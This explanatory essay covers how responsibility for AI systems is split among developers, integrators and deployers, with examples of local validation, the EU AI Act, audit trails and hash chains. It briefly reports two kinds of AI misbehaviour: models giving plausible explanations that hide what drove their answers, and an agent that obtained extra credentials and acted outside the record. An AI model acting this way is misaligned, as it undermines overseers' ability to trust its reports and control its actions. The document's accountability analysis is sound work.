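Some developers outside the EU try to keep their models out of its market. If a developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU and an integrator still builds the model into a product sold there, the integrator becomes the provider of both the model and the product, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. It would then have to document training that it did not carry out and may know little about.

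Open weights also benefit the integrator, because nobody else can change its copy of the model. It can test one version thoroughly and use it for years, but it has to watch for newly discovered flaws and replace the model when necessary. If the county builds its own tool from a downloaded model, it becomes both integrator and deployer and takes on all of this work, possibly with only a public web page for support.

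### Updates nobody announced

When the model is rented, the laboratory can change the county's tool without anyone at the county knowing. Suppose a new version ranks claims more accurately but gives every claim a slightly higher suspicion score. The tool flags any score above 80, a threshold the integrator chose using the old version. If 3% of honest claims used to score above 80 and 5% now do, a county with 40,000 honest claims will wrongly flag 2,000 of them instead of 1,200.

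CERRE describes a similar problem in a hospital. One system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An update makes the estimates more accurate for older patients. Nobody has changed the alarm system, but it now receives estimates that differ from those its maker tested it on, and it may become worse at detecting when patients deteriorate.

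Under the Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever the original developer does to it after the main training run, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). The developer must keep its documentation up to date, but neither Article 53 nor Annex XII sets a notice period before a change.

The rules for systems are stricter but harder to apply. If a change of model affects compliance and the integrator's assessment did not foresee it, the tool needs a new assessment. Article 25 makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider. On a literal reading, a laboratory that changes its model could become the provider of a fraud tool it does not know exists. It would make more sense to leave the duty to reassess the tool with the integrator, which chose to build on a model that could change, and to require the laboratory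 to warn the integrator of changes.

Only the laboratory knows about an update in advance, so it should announce the change, describe its known effects and keep the old version available long enough for customers to test the new one. The integrator should then rerun its tests and reset the threshold. The county can't be expected to detect a hidden change on the first day, but it should notice when the number of flags rises sharply and ask why before it stops more payments.

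Gradual changes are harder to catch. Ten updates that each increased wrong flags by 5% might all seem too small to require a new assessment, but together they would increase wrong flags by 63%. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that these checks would add to companies' costs.

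## What the deployer answers for in its context of use

A tool can start doing harm without any update because someone uses it on different people or acts on its output differently. A deployer such as the county should answer for these changes in use, since it sees most of them and chooses many of them, while the laboratory and the integrator see few.

### What counts as context

The context of use is everything around a system that determines how its outputs affect people. It includes the population, since the county's claimants may be older, poorer or more honest than the people whose files the integrator used for testing. It also includes the stakes, because a wrong flag does a claimant no harm if a caseworker only rereads her file, but she could lose her home if the flag stops her rent money. The staff, their training, the time they have for each file and the procedure that turns a flag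 into a decision are all part of the context too. So are how soon anyone notices an error and whether the county can put it right, since two months of back pay would not return an evicted claimant to her home.

The integrator supplies the tool for the intended purpose of choosing files that deserve a second look, and the county is responsible for keeping to that purpose. If the county connects the tool to its payment system so that every flag automatically stops the money, it is using the tool for something else, and the integrator's test results are no longer a good guide to the harm the tool might do.

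Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. A caseworker who has to close sixty files a day will be tempted to treat a flag as a verdict. The integrator should expect this and can display the evidence beside each flag so that caseworkers can check it quickly. The county still answers for setting the quota. But if the county gave its list of flagged claimants to private landlords, who then turned those people away, the integrator could hardly have foreseen it, and the county alone would answer for it.

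### The same tool in a different county

Suppose the fraud tool catches 90% of false claims and clears 95% of honest ones. The integrator tested it in a city where 10% of claims were false, and two thirds of the claims the tool flagged were indeed false. A county then buys it to screen 100,000 claims, of which only 1% are false.

| | City rate: 10% false | County rate: 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| Claims screened | 100,000 | 100,000 |
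| False claims flagged | 9,000 | 900 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,500 | 4,950 |
| All flags | 13,500 | 5,850 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |

In both the city and the county, the tool flags 90% of false claims and 5% of honest ones, so a false claim is 18 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 18. In the city, those odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 2 to 1. In the county, they start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 2 to 11. For two thirds of the county's flags to be right, as in the city, the tool would have to clear about 99.5% of honest claims instead of 95%, making about one eleventh as many false accusations.

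Whether the county should still use the tool depends on what the county does with a flag. If it suspends payments before checking, it takes rent money from 4,950 honest households to catch 900 false claims, which seems very hard to justify. But if a flag only leads a caseworker to spend half an hour checking the file and phoning the claimant, the tool is a fairly good way to decide whom to call. The county then spends a little over three hours of staff time for each false claim it finds, compared with about 50 hours if it picked files at random.

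The county can't do this calculation from the integrator's documents alone, because it probably doesn't know how many of the claims it receives are false. It needs local validation, which means testing the system on its own cases, with its own staff and procedures. In a simple version, caseworkers would thoroughly check 200 randomly chosen flags before the county stops any payments. They would probably find about 31 of them correct. The county could then be 95% confident that the true share of correct flags was between roughly 11% and 21%, far below two thirds. At half an hour per flag, the check would take 100 hours.

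Finding out how many false claims the tool misses is much harder. About 100 of the 94,150 claims it clears are false, so caseworkers would have to check more than 900 cleared files, on average, to find one. But the county can protect honest claimants without knowing how many false claims the tool misses.

### What happened when hospitals checked

Hospitals have more experience with this problem than benefits offices. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

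*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the Epic Sepsis Model against the records of 27,697 patients and their 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study was retrospective and covered stays from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

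Researchers often judge such models by how often they rank a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the model scored 0.63. At the study's alert setting, it caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were false.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But a higher threshold would also have missed more patients with sepsis, and the model was already missing two thirds of them.

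One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the gap did not mean Epic had miscalculated, and explained that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order may come too late to help. A supplier's accuracy figure can therefore be correct without measuring what the deployer needs to know.

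*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) supports Michigan's result. It combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, with more than 2.3 million patients, and found a pooled score of 0.65 for the sepsis model. In one of those studies, the model scored between 0.54 and 0.72 at nine different hospitals, so a single hospital could have learned little from even a good average. Epic's model for end-of-life care also scored well below the company's claim, at 0.76 against 0.89. Its model for patients whose condition is getting worse scored 0.79, close to the claimed 0.80. A hospital could not have known in advance which of Epic's claims were accurate.

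Epic replaced the sepsis model in 2022 with a version that each hospital system can adjust using its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. This time Epic's claim was sound. It had reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four systems got between 0.82 and 0.92. But the systems still needed very different settings to each catch 60% of sepsis cases.

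| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Ranking score | Alert setting needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because MetroHealth had a much lower base rate of sepsis.

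Local procedure also affected the results. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless staff have a blood count. In Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and before a blood count was available, so the model gave no reliable warning for them. Faster laboratory results might help such patients, but improving the model's ranking score would not.

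The study has limits as evidence for local adjustment. All four systems adjusted the model, so the results don't show how it would have performed without adjustment. The alerts were also live, so they may have led doctors to order tests and antibiotics that then counted as signs of sepsis. This is less of a worry because Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model arrived. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

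### Voters asking chatbots

People ask chatbots how to vote. Before the US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, which it and Gardner (2026) describe in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The testers asked common questions worded exactly as they appeared in Google's autocomplete suggestions.

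In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When the testers asked in Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

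A product that a deployer builds on a model may give better or worse answers than the developer's own public app. Suppose a local newspaper builds a voting guide on Claude. Its editors may have liked the answers in Claude's public app, but their guide could have different instructions and safeguards. They would have to test the guide itself, with their own state's deadlines and in every language their readers use.

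With the public app, Anthropic can't leave responsibility for the context of use to a separate deployer, because it built the model and runs the service, and EU law does not count someone who asks a question for private purposes as a deployer. Anthropic can also expect these questions. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on the app concern elections or voting, based on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week. It lists directing people to accurate voting information among the company's safeguards.

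The consequences of an error should affect how cautious the service is. A county can repay a claimant after a mistake, but a voter who misses the deadline because of one can't get that vote back. It seems sensible for a chatbot to send people to the official page for voting dates and rules, even if it answers most other political questions itself.

### Articles 26 and 27

The EU's AI Act turns some of this into legal duties for high-risk uses such as the fraud tool, starting in December 2027.

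Article 26, as the EU adopted it in 2024, covers deployers of high-risk systems generally. The county must follow the integrator's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the county controls the data that go into the tool, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. It must monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and alert the integrator and the regulator. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell claimants that it uses the tool in decisions about them.

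Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer with a recruitment tool has the duties in Article 26 but not this one. The county would have to describe:

- the procedure in which it will use the tool, and how long and how often it will use it
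- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain

This list comes close to describing the context of use, but neither article expressly requires the county to measure the tool's accuracy on its own claims before relying on it. The county could describe its claimants, mention the risk of wrong flags, name a responsible manager and never learn that 85% of the tool's flags are wrong. The required monitoring might eventually reveal the problem, but by then the county could have stopped thousands of payments. Requiring the county to check a sample of flags first would protect claimants better than requiring a longer description.

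The county can't escape these duties by outsourcing more of the work. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that AI agents make it easy to move a task to another company, but not the responsibility for its result. Responsibility tends to stay with the organisation that uses the result when checking it is expensive or when a contract can't transfer the blame. They illustrate this theory with examples from law, auditing and medicine but don't test it on data. It fits the county well, because a claimant who loses her rent money will complain to the benefits office even if another company processed her file.

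Hydari and Muzaffar also identify a risk that deployers create for themselves, which they call "rule debt". An organisation's rules used to be part of software that somebody owned, tested and updated. With an agent, a caseworker can make a new rule by typing a sentence, such as an instruction to treat a missing letter from a landlord as suspicious. Nobody has approved or tested this rule, and another caseworker may have written a different one. The integrator's validation can't cover rules written after it was done. If the county lets staff instruct an agent, it needs to know what those instructions are.

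### Small deployers

Many deployers lack the skill to do all this. A county benefits office may have no statistician, and a school or small clinic almost certainly has none. Even hospitals, which employ many people who understand medical statistics, commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues point out. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and that the 2026 amendments postponed the problem without fixing it. Small organisations that cannot meet the duties may give up useful tools, or hire a consultant to write an assessment that nobody reads.

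This is a serious problem, but exempting small deployers would be a poor solution. The integrator can't take over the whole task because it doesn't know how many of the county's claims are false or what happens after a claim is flagged. If the county doesn't check, nobody will, and honest claimants will be harmed.

The most useful checks are also simpler than the objection implies. Checking 200 flags requires staff who can tell a false claim from an honest one, and a benefits office has such staff. In a smaller office with 2,000 claims and the same fraud rate, the tool would raise about 117 flags a year, and staff could check them all in about 60 hours.

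An office that can't check a system's accuracy can usually still limit the harm from its errors. For example, phoning a claimant before suspending her payment takes no statistical skill and prevents most of the harm from a wrong flag.

These replies work less well when outcomes take years to appear. A small clinic using a model that predicts which patients will die within five years can't check it by rereading files, and may never have enough patients to test it. Small offices have a similar problem with small groups, because a handful of handwritten forms won't show whether the tool treats pensioners unfairly. Deployers would have to pool their results, perhaps through the integrator or a national agency. Until then, a small deployer has good reason not to base important decisions on the model.

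### Which uses a developer may forbid

In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, took roughly the position that the deployer alone should decide what the context of use permits. This might seem to follow from the deployer's responsibility for that context.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and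 three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The department fears that a model with too many restrictions could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Its demand also implies that the law, rather than a supplier's contract, should limit what the armed forces do. Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

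The two prohibitions need separate justifications. The one on autonomous weapons rests on a claim about how well the model performs, and the developer has good evidence on that. The department knows far more about the battlefield, and unlike a small county it can afford its own tests. But if its supplier warns that a model is not good enough for a task where errors kill people, the department should have strong test results of its own before going ahead. The developer's knowledge clearly supports a duty to warn but gives weaker support for a veto, because the department might test the model and reasonably reach a different conclusion.

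The prohibition on surveillance applies however well the model performs, since a model that is very good at watching people might do more harm than a bad one. Anthropic has no special expertise about how much surveillance a democracy should allow, which is a good reason for legislators to decide. But leaving the matter to the deployer assumes that someone can hold the deployer to account. People under secret surveillance may never find out, so they can't object as a claimant can when her rent money stops. A supplier's refusal is a crude safeguard, but it may be one of the few that operate before the harm occurs.

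The department's worry about sudden shutdowns is also fair, because the harm from a refusal depends on the context. A claimant waits a little longer if the fraud tool refuses to read a file, but a model that refuses in the middle of a military operation could kill people. This is a strong reason to agree on the limits before the work begins, and for the department to use another supplier if it can't accept them. It is a weaker reason to punish a company that stated its limits openly.

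The courts have considered the narrower question of whether the government could lawfully treat the refusal as a security risk, and they have given different answers under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of two parallel designations as unlawful retaliation. She found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

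On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

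On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. If the ruling stands, developers may still write limits on military use into their contracts, but the Pentagon can exclude them from its supply chain for doing so.

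## Audit trails: what to record, how to protect it and who keeps it

Suppose the claimant takes the county to court over the two months she went without rent money. The county replies that a caseworker checked her file properly before stopping the payments. The caseworker closes sixty files a day and can't remember this one, and the integrator has since updated the tool. The court can test the county's account only if someone recorded the events as they happened, in a form that nobody could secretly change later.

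### Logs, documents and explanations

An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what a system and its operators did. Most software already keeps logs, but engineers design them for finding faults and can often edit or delete entries. An entry may also show that a server answered in two seconds without showing what the answer was. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) observes that the usual monitoring tools for AI agents assume that one organisation both writes and reads the record. That is fine for repairing a system, but not for a dispute in which that organisation would gain from changing the record.

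Documentation describes how a system is supposed to work. The integrator's documents may state that a caseworker reviews every flag, but they can't show whether anyone reviewed a particular flag. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, calls documentation the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability. It also points out that a system can stop matching its documents after release, as people change its instructions or the files it searches.

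The tool's own explanation is weaker evidence still, because it may not reflect how the model reached its output. Reed and colleagues point out that the same is true of the step-by-step reasoning some models write out. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Language models then chose A more often for new questions, even when A was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

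Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their record. This reasoning varies between models and versions, it can contain private information or trade secrets, and suppliers may forbid customers to store it. But the county should keep the short reason shown on the caseworker's screen, because the caseworker read it before stopping the payments. That makes it good evidence of what influenced the caseworker, even if it doesn't reliably show what influenced the model.

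### The record of one decision

To reconstruct the claimant's case, an investigator would need roughly these entries:

| Field | Entry in the claimant's case | Who has it first |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The laboratory's model and the integrator's tool, as they were that day | Laboratory and integrator |
| Instructions | The integrator's prompt, the threshold of 80 and any rule a caseworker had added | Integrator and county |
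| Input | The scan of her handwritten form, exactly as the tool received it | County |
| Sources consulted | Her tenancy record and last year's claim | County |
| Output | A score of 84, the flag and the short reason | Integrator |
| Human action and reason | A named caseworker opened the file for 25 seconds and chose "suspend", giving no reason | County |
| Time | When each of these steps happened | All three |
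| Final effect | Two missed rent payments, and the date the county restored them | County |

No organisation has all of this at the start. Each record therefore needs a shared reference number, or nobody can match the laboratory's entry with the county's. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that logging is common but still has no standard template for recording how a system produced a particular output.

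An office is more likely to lose the instructions than any other entry in the audit trail, because the typed rules that Hydari and Muzaffar warn about have no version history. The trail should therefore contain the wording in force on the day. A link to a shared page is not enough, because somebody may have edited it since.

An investigator can use the first four entries to look for the cause of the flag without relying on the tool's explanation. They can run the same version on the claimant's handwritten form and on a typed copy, repeating each test many times because a language model's output can vary between runs. If the handwritten form scores above 80 in 45 of 50 runs and the typed copy does so in only 4, handwriting is the likely cause, even if the tool gave a different reason. The record is of limited use for this test unless the laboratory still has the old version of the model.

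The county should also record the claims that the tool did not flag. One file can show that the tool misread a form, but finding out whether it treats handwritten forms worse than typed ones requires comparing many files.

### How linked fingerprints expose tampering

A hash function turns any digital content into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. In a hash chain, a computer calculates each record's hash from the record's content and the previous record's hash, so each hash also depends on all earlier records.

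A toy version with three records shows how this works. To calculate each record's fingerprint, we add the number in the record to seven times the previous fingerprint and keep the last two digits of the result. For the first record, we use zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Record | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspicion score | 84 | 84 + 7 × 0 = 84 | 84 |
| 2. Seconds the caseworker had the file open | 25 | 25 + 7 × 84 = 613 | 13 |
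| 3. Dollars of rent support suspended | 640 | 640 + 7 × 13 = 731 | 31 |

Suppose a manager changes 25 seconds to 900, so that the caseworker seems to have spent 15 minutes on the file. The second record should now have the fingerprint 88, because 900 + 588 = 1,488, but the stored fingerprint is still 13. If the manager replaces the 13 with 88, the third record's fingerprint should become 56, but the stored one is 31. The manager can hide the change only by recalculating every fingerprint from the second record onward.

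Someone who controls every copy can do that. The new chain of 84, 88 and 56 is consistent, so nothing in it shows that it is forged. But if the county had sent the last fingerprint to an outside body on the day of the decision, that body would have 31 where the county's chain now has 56. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, lets the operator copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage for this reason.

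In the toy example, changing 25 seconds to 125 gives 713, which also ends in 13, so nobody would notice the change. Real systems avoid this flaw by using functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different records share a fingerprint.

The end of a chain is its weakest point, because no later record depends on the last one. In a short test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the chain exposed changes to an entry's time, tool or identity, but not the removal of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the county's case, an official could delete the last hour of records before anyone else had a copy.

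A hash chain also can't show whether an entry was true when somebody made it. If the caseworker types "phoned the claimant" without having phoned her, the chain will still pass verification. It also can't show what nobody recorded. Suppose a caseworker pastes the claim into a public chatbot, asks whether it looks honest, and then suspends the payments in the county's system. The chain will have no gap, because it links only the records that exist. An investigator would have to find the missing step from other evidence, such as the office's network traffic or the caseworker's own account.

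### When an agent acts through tools

So far the tool has produced a flag and a person has acted on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues base their Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, published in August 2026, on the same arrangement. The framework has four layers: the model and its origins, the application built around it, human oversight, and governance, including audits and redress. In every layer, people must be able to reconstruct important decisions, a named person must answer for each one, and somebody must watch for changes.

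In one example, a clinician asks a model to summarise a patient's options for drugs that prevent blood clots. The record identifies the model's version and links each claim in the summary to a medical guideline. The clinician rejects one unsupported sentence, and the record includes the rejection and the reason. If a later audit finds that the model often fails to answer a certain kind of question, the hospital changes the system and records the change.

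Chaturvedi and colleagues present the framework as a synthesis of existing research and acknowledge that nobody has tested it in practice. They compare it with 14 other frameworks and find that only theirs meets all seven criteria, but they chose the criteria and did the scoring themselves. They also treat the EU's high-risk duties as having applied since August 2026, although the EU had postponed them. Their most useful observation for the county is that accountability most often fails at the boundary between the application and the model. The county can't order the laboratory to keep a record or announce a change, so it has to rely on its contract and the law.

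Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent breaks the framework's main assumption, because it may act before any human sees its output. Suppose the county asks an agent to clear a backlog of claims. The agent reads a claimant's letter, looks up her tenancy, emails her landlord to ask whether she lives there, and suspends her payment. Even if its final summary is accurate, the landlord now knows that the county suspects the claimant. A record of the agent's text alone could omit the email, who allowed the agent to send it, and whether anyone approved it.

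The records must therefore attach to actions and permissions. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight fields for each action:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that the system checked, and the result
- any human approval, including who gave it and what they saw when they did
- the exact command that ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and earlier results that the agent drew on
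- the versions of the software
- who delegated the task, and with what authority

Recording the agent's proposed action separately from the command that ran can settle disputes between suppliers. If the agent proposed emailing the landlord's public enquiry address but the message went to the landlord personally, the fault is probably in the integrator's software. The delegation field matters when one company's agent gives work to another's, because without it each company may claim that the other authorised the work.

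They built this recorder and measured it with different levels of protection, starting with a hash chain. They then added batches, in which the system repeatedly combines the fingerprints of 100 records in pairs until only one remains. An auditor can use about seven other fingerprints to check that a record belongs to its batch, without reading the other 99 records. Finally, they stored each batch's fingerprint on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. They tested each version against four kinds of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 records.

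| Protection | Typical time per record (millionths of a second) | Edits found | Deletions found | Reordering found | Forked histories found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and batches | 49 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, batches and public deposit | 48 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the final record. In a forked history, two logs agree up to some point and then differ, so the county could show one to the claimant and the other to a regulator. Each log is internally consistent, and only the public deposit shows which one the county committed to first.

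The structure of the records also made them easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that the system had run on a harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. Easier searching matters to a claimant whose lawyer can afford only a day of an expert's time.

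These are good results for a prototype, but most of the logs were synthetic. The real ones came from five coding tasks with a total of 38 actions, none of which involved a human approval or a handover to another agent. The recorder was compared with a plain log rather than a mature audit product, and no independent investigator tried using it to investigate a real incident.

The larger problem is that the recorder only covers actions that pass through it. An agent that obtains other credentials, as OpenAI's did in July, can act unrecorded. The county can reduce this risk by letting the agent send email or change payments only through a gateway that records each request. Special hardware could also prove to an outsider that the gateway is running the intended software, though Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work.

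### Six months of logs and years of claims

From December 2027, when the AI Act's high-risk duties reach the fraud tool, Article 12 will require the integrator to build the tool so that it records events automatically throughout its life. It must record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the tool in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

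The Act leaves the contents of the fraud tool's log fairly open. It does not expressly require the log to include the caseworker's reason or the missed rent payments, which may be in a different system. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the Act also does not prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

The integrator and the county must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The integrator must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the tool on the market. A court hearing the claimant's case in the fourth year could therefore have detailed documentation of how the tool was meant to work but no logs showing what it did in her case.

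People usually have much longer than six months to bring a claim for compensation. The ordinary period is five years in France, and in England, which is outside the EU, it is six years for most claims in contract and negligence. The EU's revised product liability rules give an injured person three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The outer limit is normally ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. These rules cover injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss.

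In Germany the ordinary limitation period is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the person learned of the claim. Suppose a German county stops a claimant's payments on 1 March 2028 and she finds out the same day. She normally has until 31 December 2031 to sue. A county that kept its logs for only six months could delete them on 1 September 2028, 40 months before her deadline. A court could then no longer order the county to disclose them.

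Six months is only the minimum, and a benefits office would struggle to justify it for a tool whose errors can lead to lawsuits years later. The sensible period is the time allowed for claims plus a few months for late papers to arrive. As soon as a person complains, the county should stop the automatic deletion of her records and tell the integrator and the laboratory to do the same.

Technical standards may fill in some of what the Act leaves open. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). Voting on an earlier draft closed on 11 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026)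 reports that by 5 June the standard had reached its final draft, and a European standard that builds on it, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, now dates the international standard to 2026 but still lists the European version of it as a final draft.

The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has sections on storage, retention, privacy and the protection of logs, and on reassessing which events to record as a system changes. It is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, so it should help the integrator more than the county. The European Parliament reported in October that one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. An integrator that designs its logs now can work from drafts but can't yet rely on the presumption of conformity.

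### The Post Office and Horizon

A record can be kept for years and still be useless to someone accused on the basis of it. From 1999 the UK's Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that was not AI. Independent subpostmasters ran most branches, and when Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded that they repay it and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences including theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. Many had done nothing wrong. Software errors could make Horizon report shortfalls that did not exist.

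Subpostmasters could see the shortfall on their screens but had little means of finding its cause. Fujitsu held much fuller records of what the system had done. The Post Office could ask for them, but in many of the prosecutions it never did, as the Court of Appeal found in 2021. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, sometimes in ways that made it look as if the branch had made the change. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu could do this.

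The law made the problem worse, because from 2000 courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The subpostmasters needed such evidence to defend themselves, but it was in the hands of the organisations that accused them or supplied the case against them. In 2007 Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire and had no lawyer, lost a civil case over a shortfall that he blamed on the computer. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

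It took a group of 555 claimants to obtain enough internal records to challenge Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. These included Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing. In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

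A hash chain alone would not have prevented this, since it would have preserved a false shortfall just as well as a true one. The subpostmasters needed access to the full record of their own branches, a list of everyone who had changed it, and the supplier's list of known faults. The benefits claimant needs the same. Her file may show a score of 84 and nothing unusual, while the integrator has complaints from other counties about handwritten forms. An audit trail for her case should therefore include the faults that the suppliers knew about on the day of the decision. She should be able to see the evidence without first having to prove that the tool was faulty.

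### Privacy, cost and custody

Keeping all this for years can intrude on the privacy of the people in the record. The claimant's file may describe her income, her health and who lives with her. The entries on the caseworker track their working day second by second, and a manager could use them for purposes unrelated to wrong flags. European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, though it lets an organisation refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims.

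Operators can reduce the risk by storing the content separately from the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator encrypts the content of each record and erases it when the retention period ends, but keeps the fingerprints, the decisions and a note of the erasure, so the chain still passes its checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every record its own key, so that an auditor investigating three records out of a thousand can open only those three. The protection fails if someone obtains the key to a whole batch, for example through a court order. Fingerprints can also reveal content. Anyone can work out a date of birth from its fingerprint by trying every possible date, unless the system mixes in a secret.

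Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying the keys satisfies data protection law in every case. Destroying them can also hurt the person whose privacy it protects. The county could still prove when it made a decision about the claimant, but nobody could prove that the decision was wrong. The county should offer her a copy of the record before erasing it.

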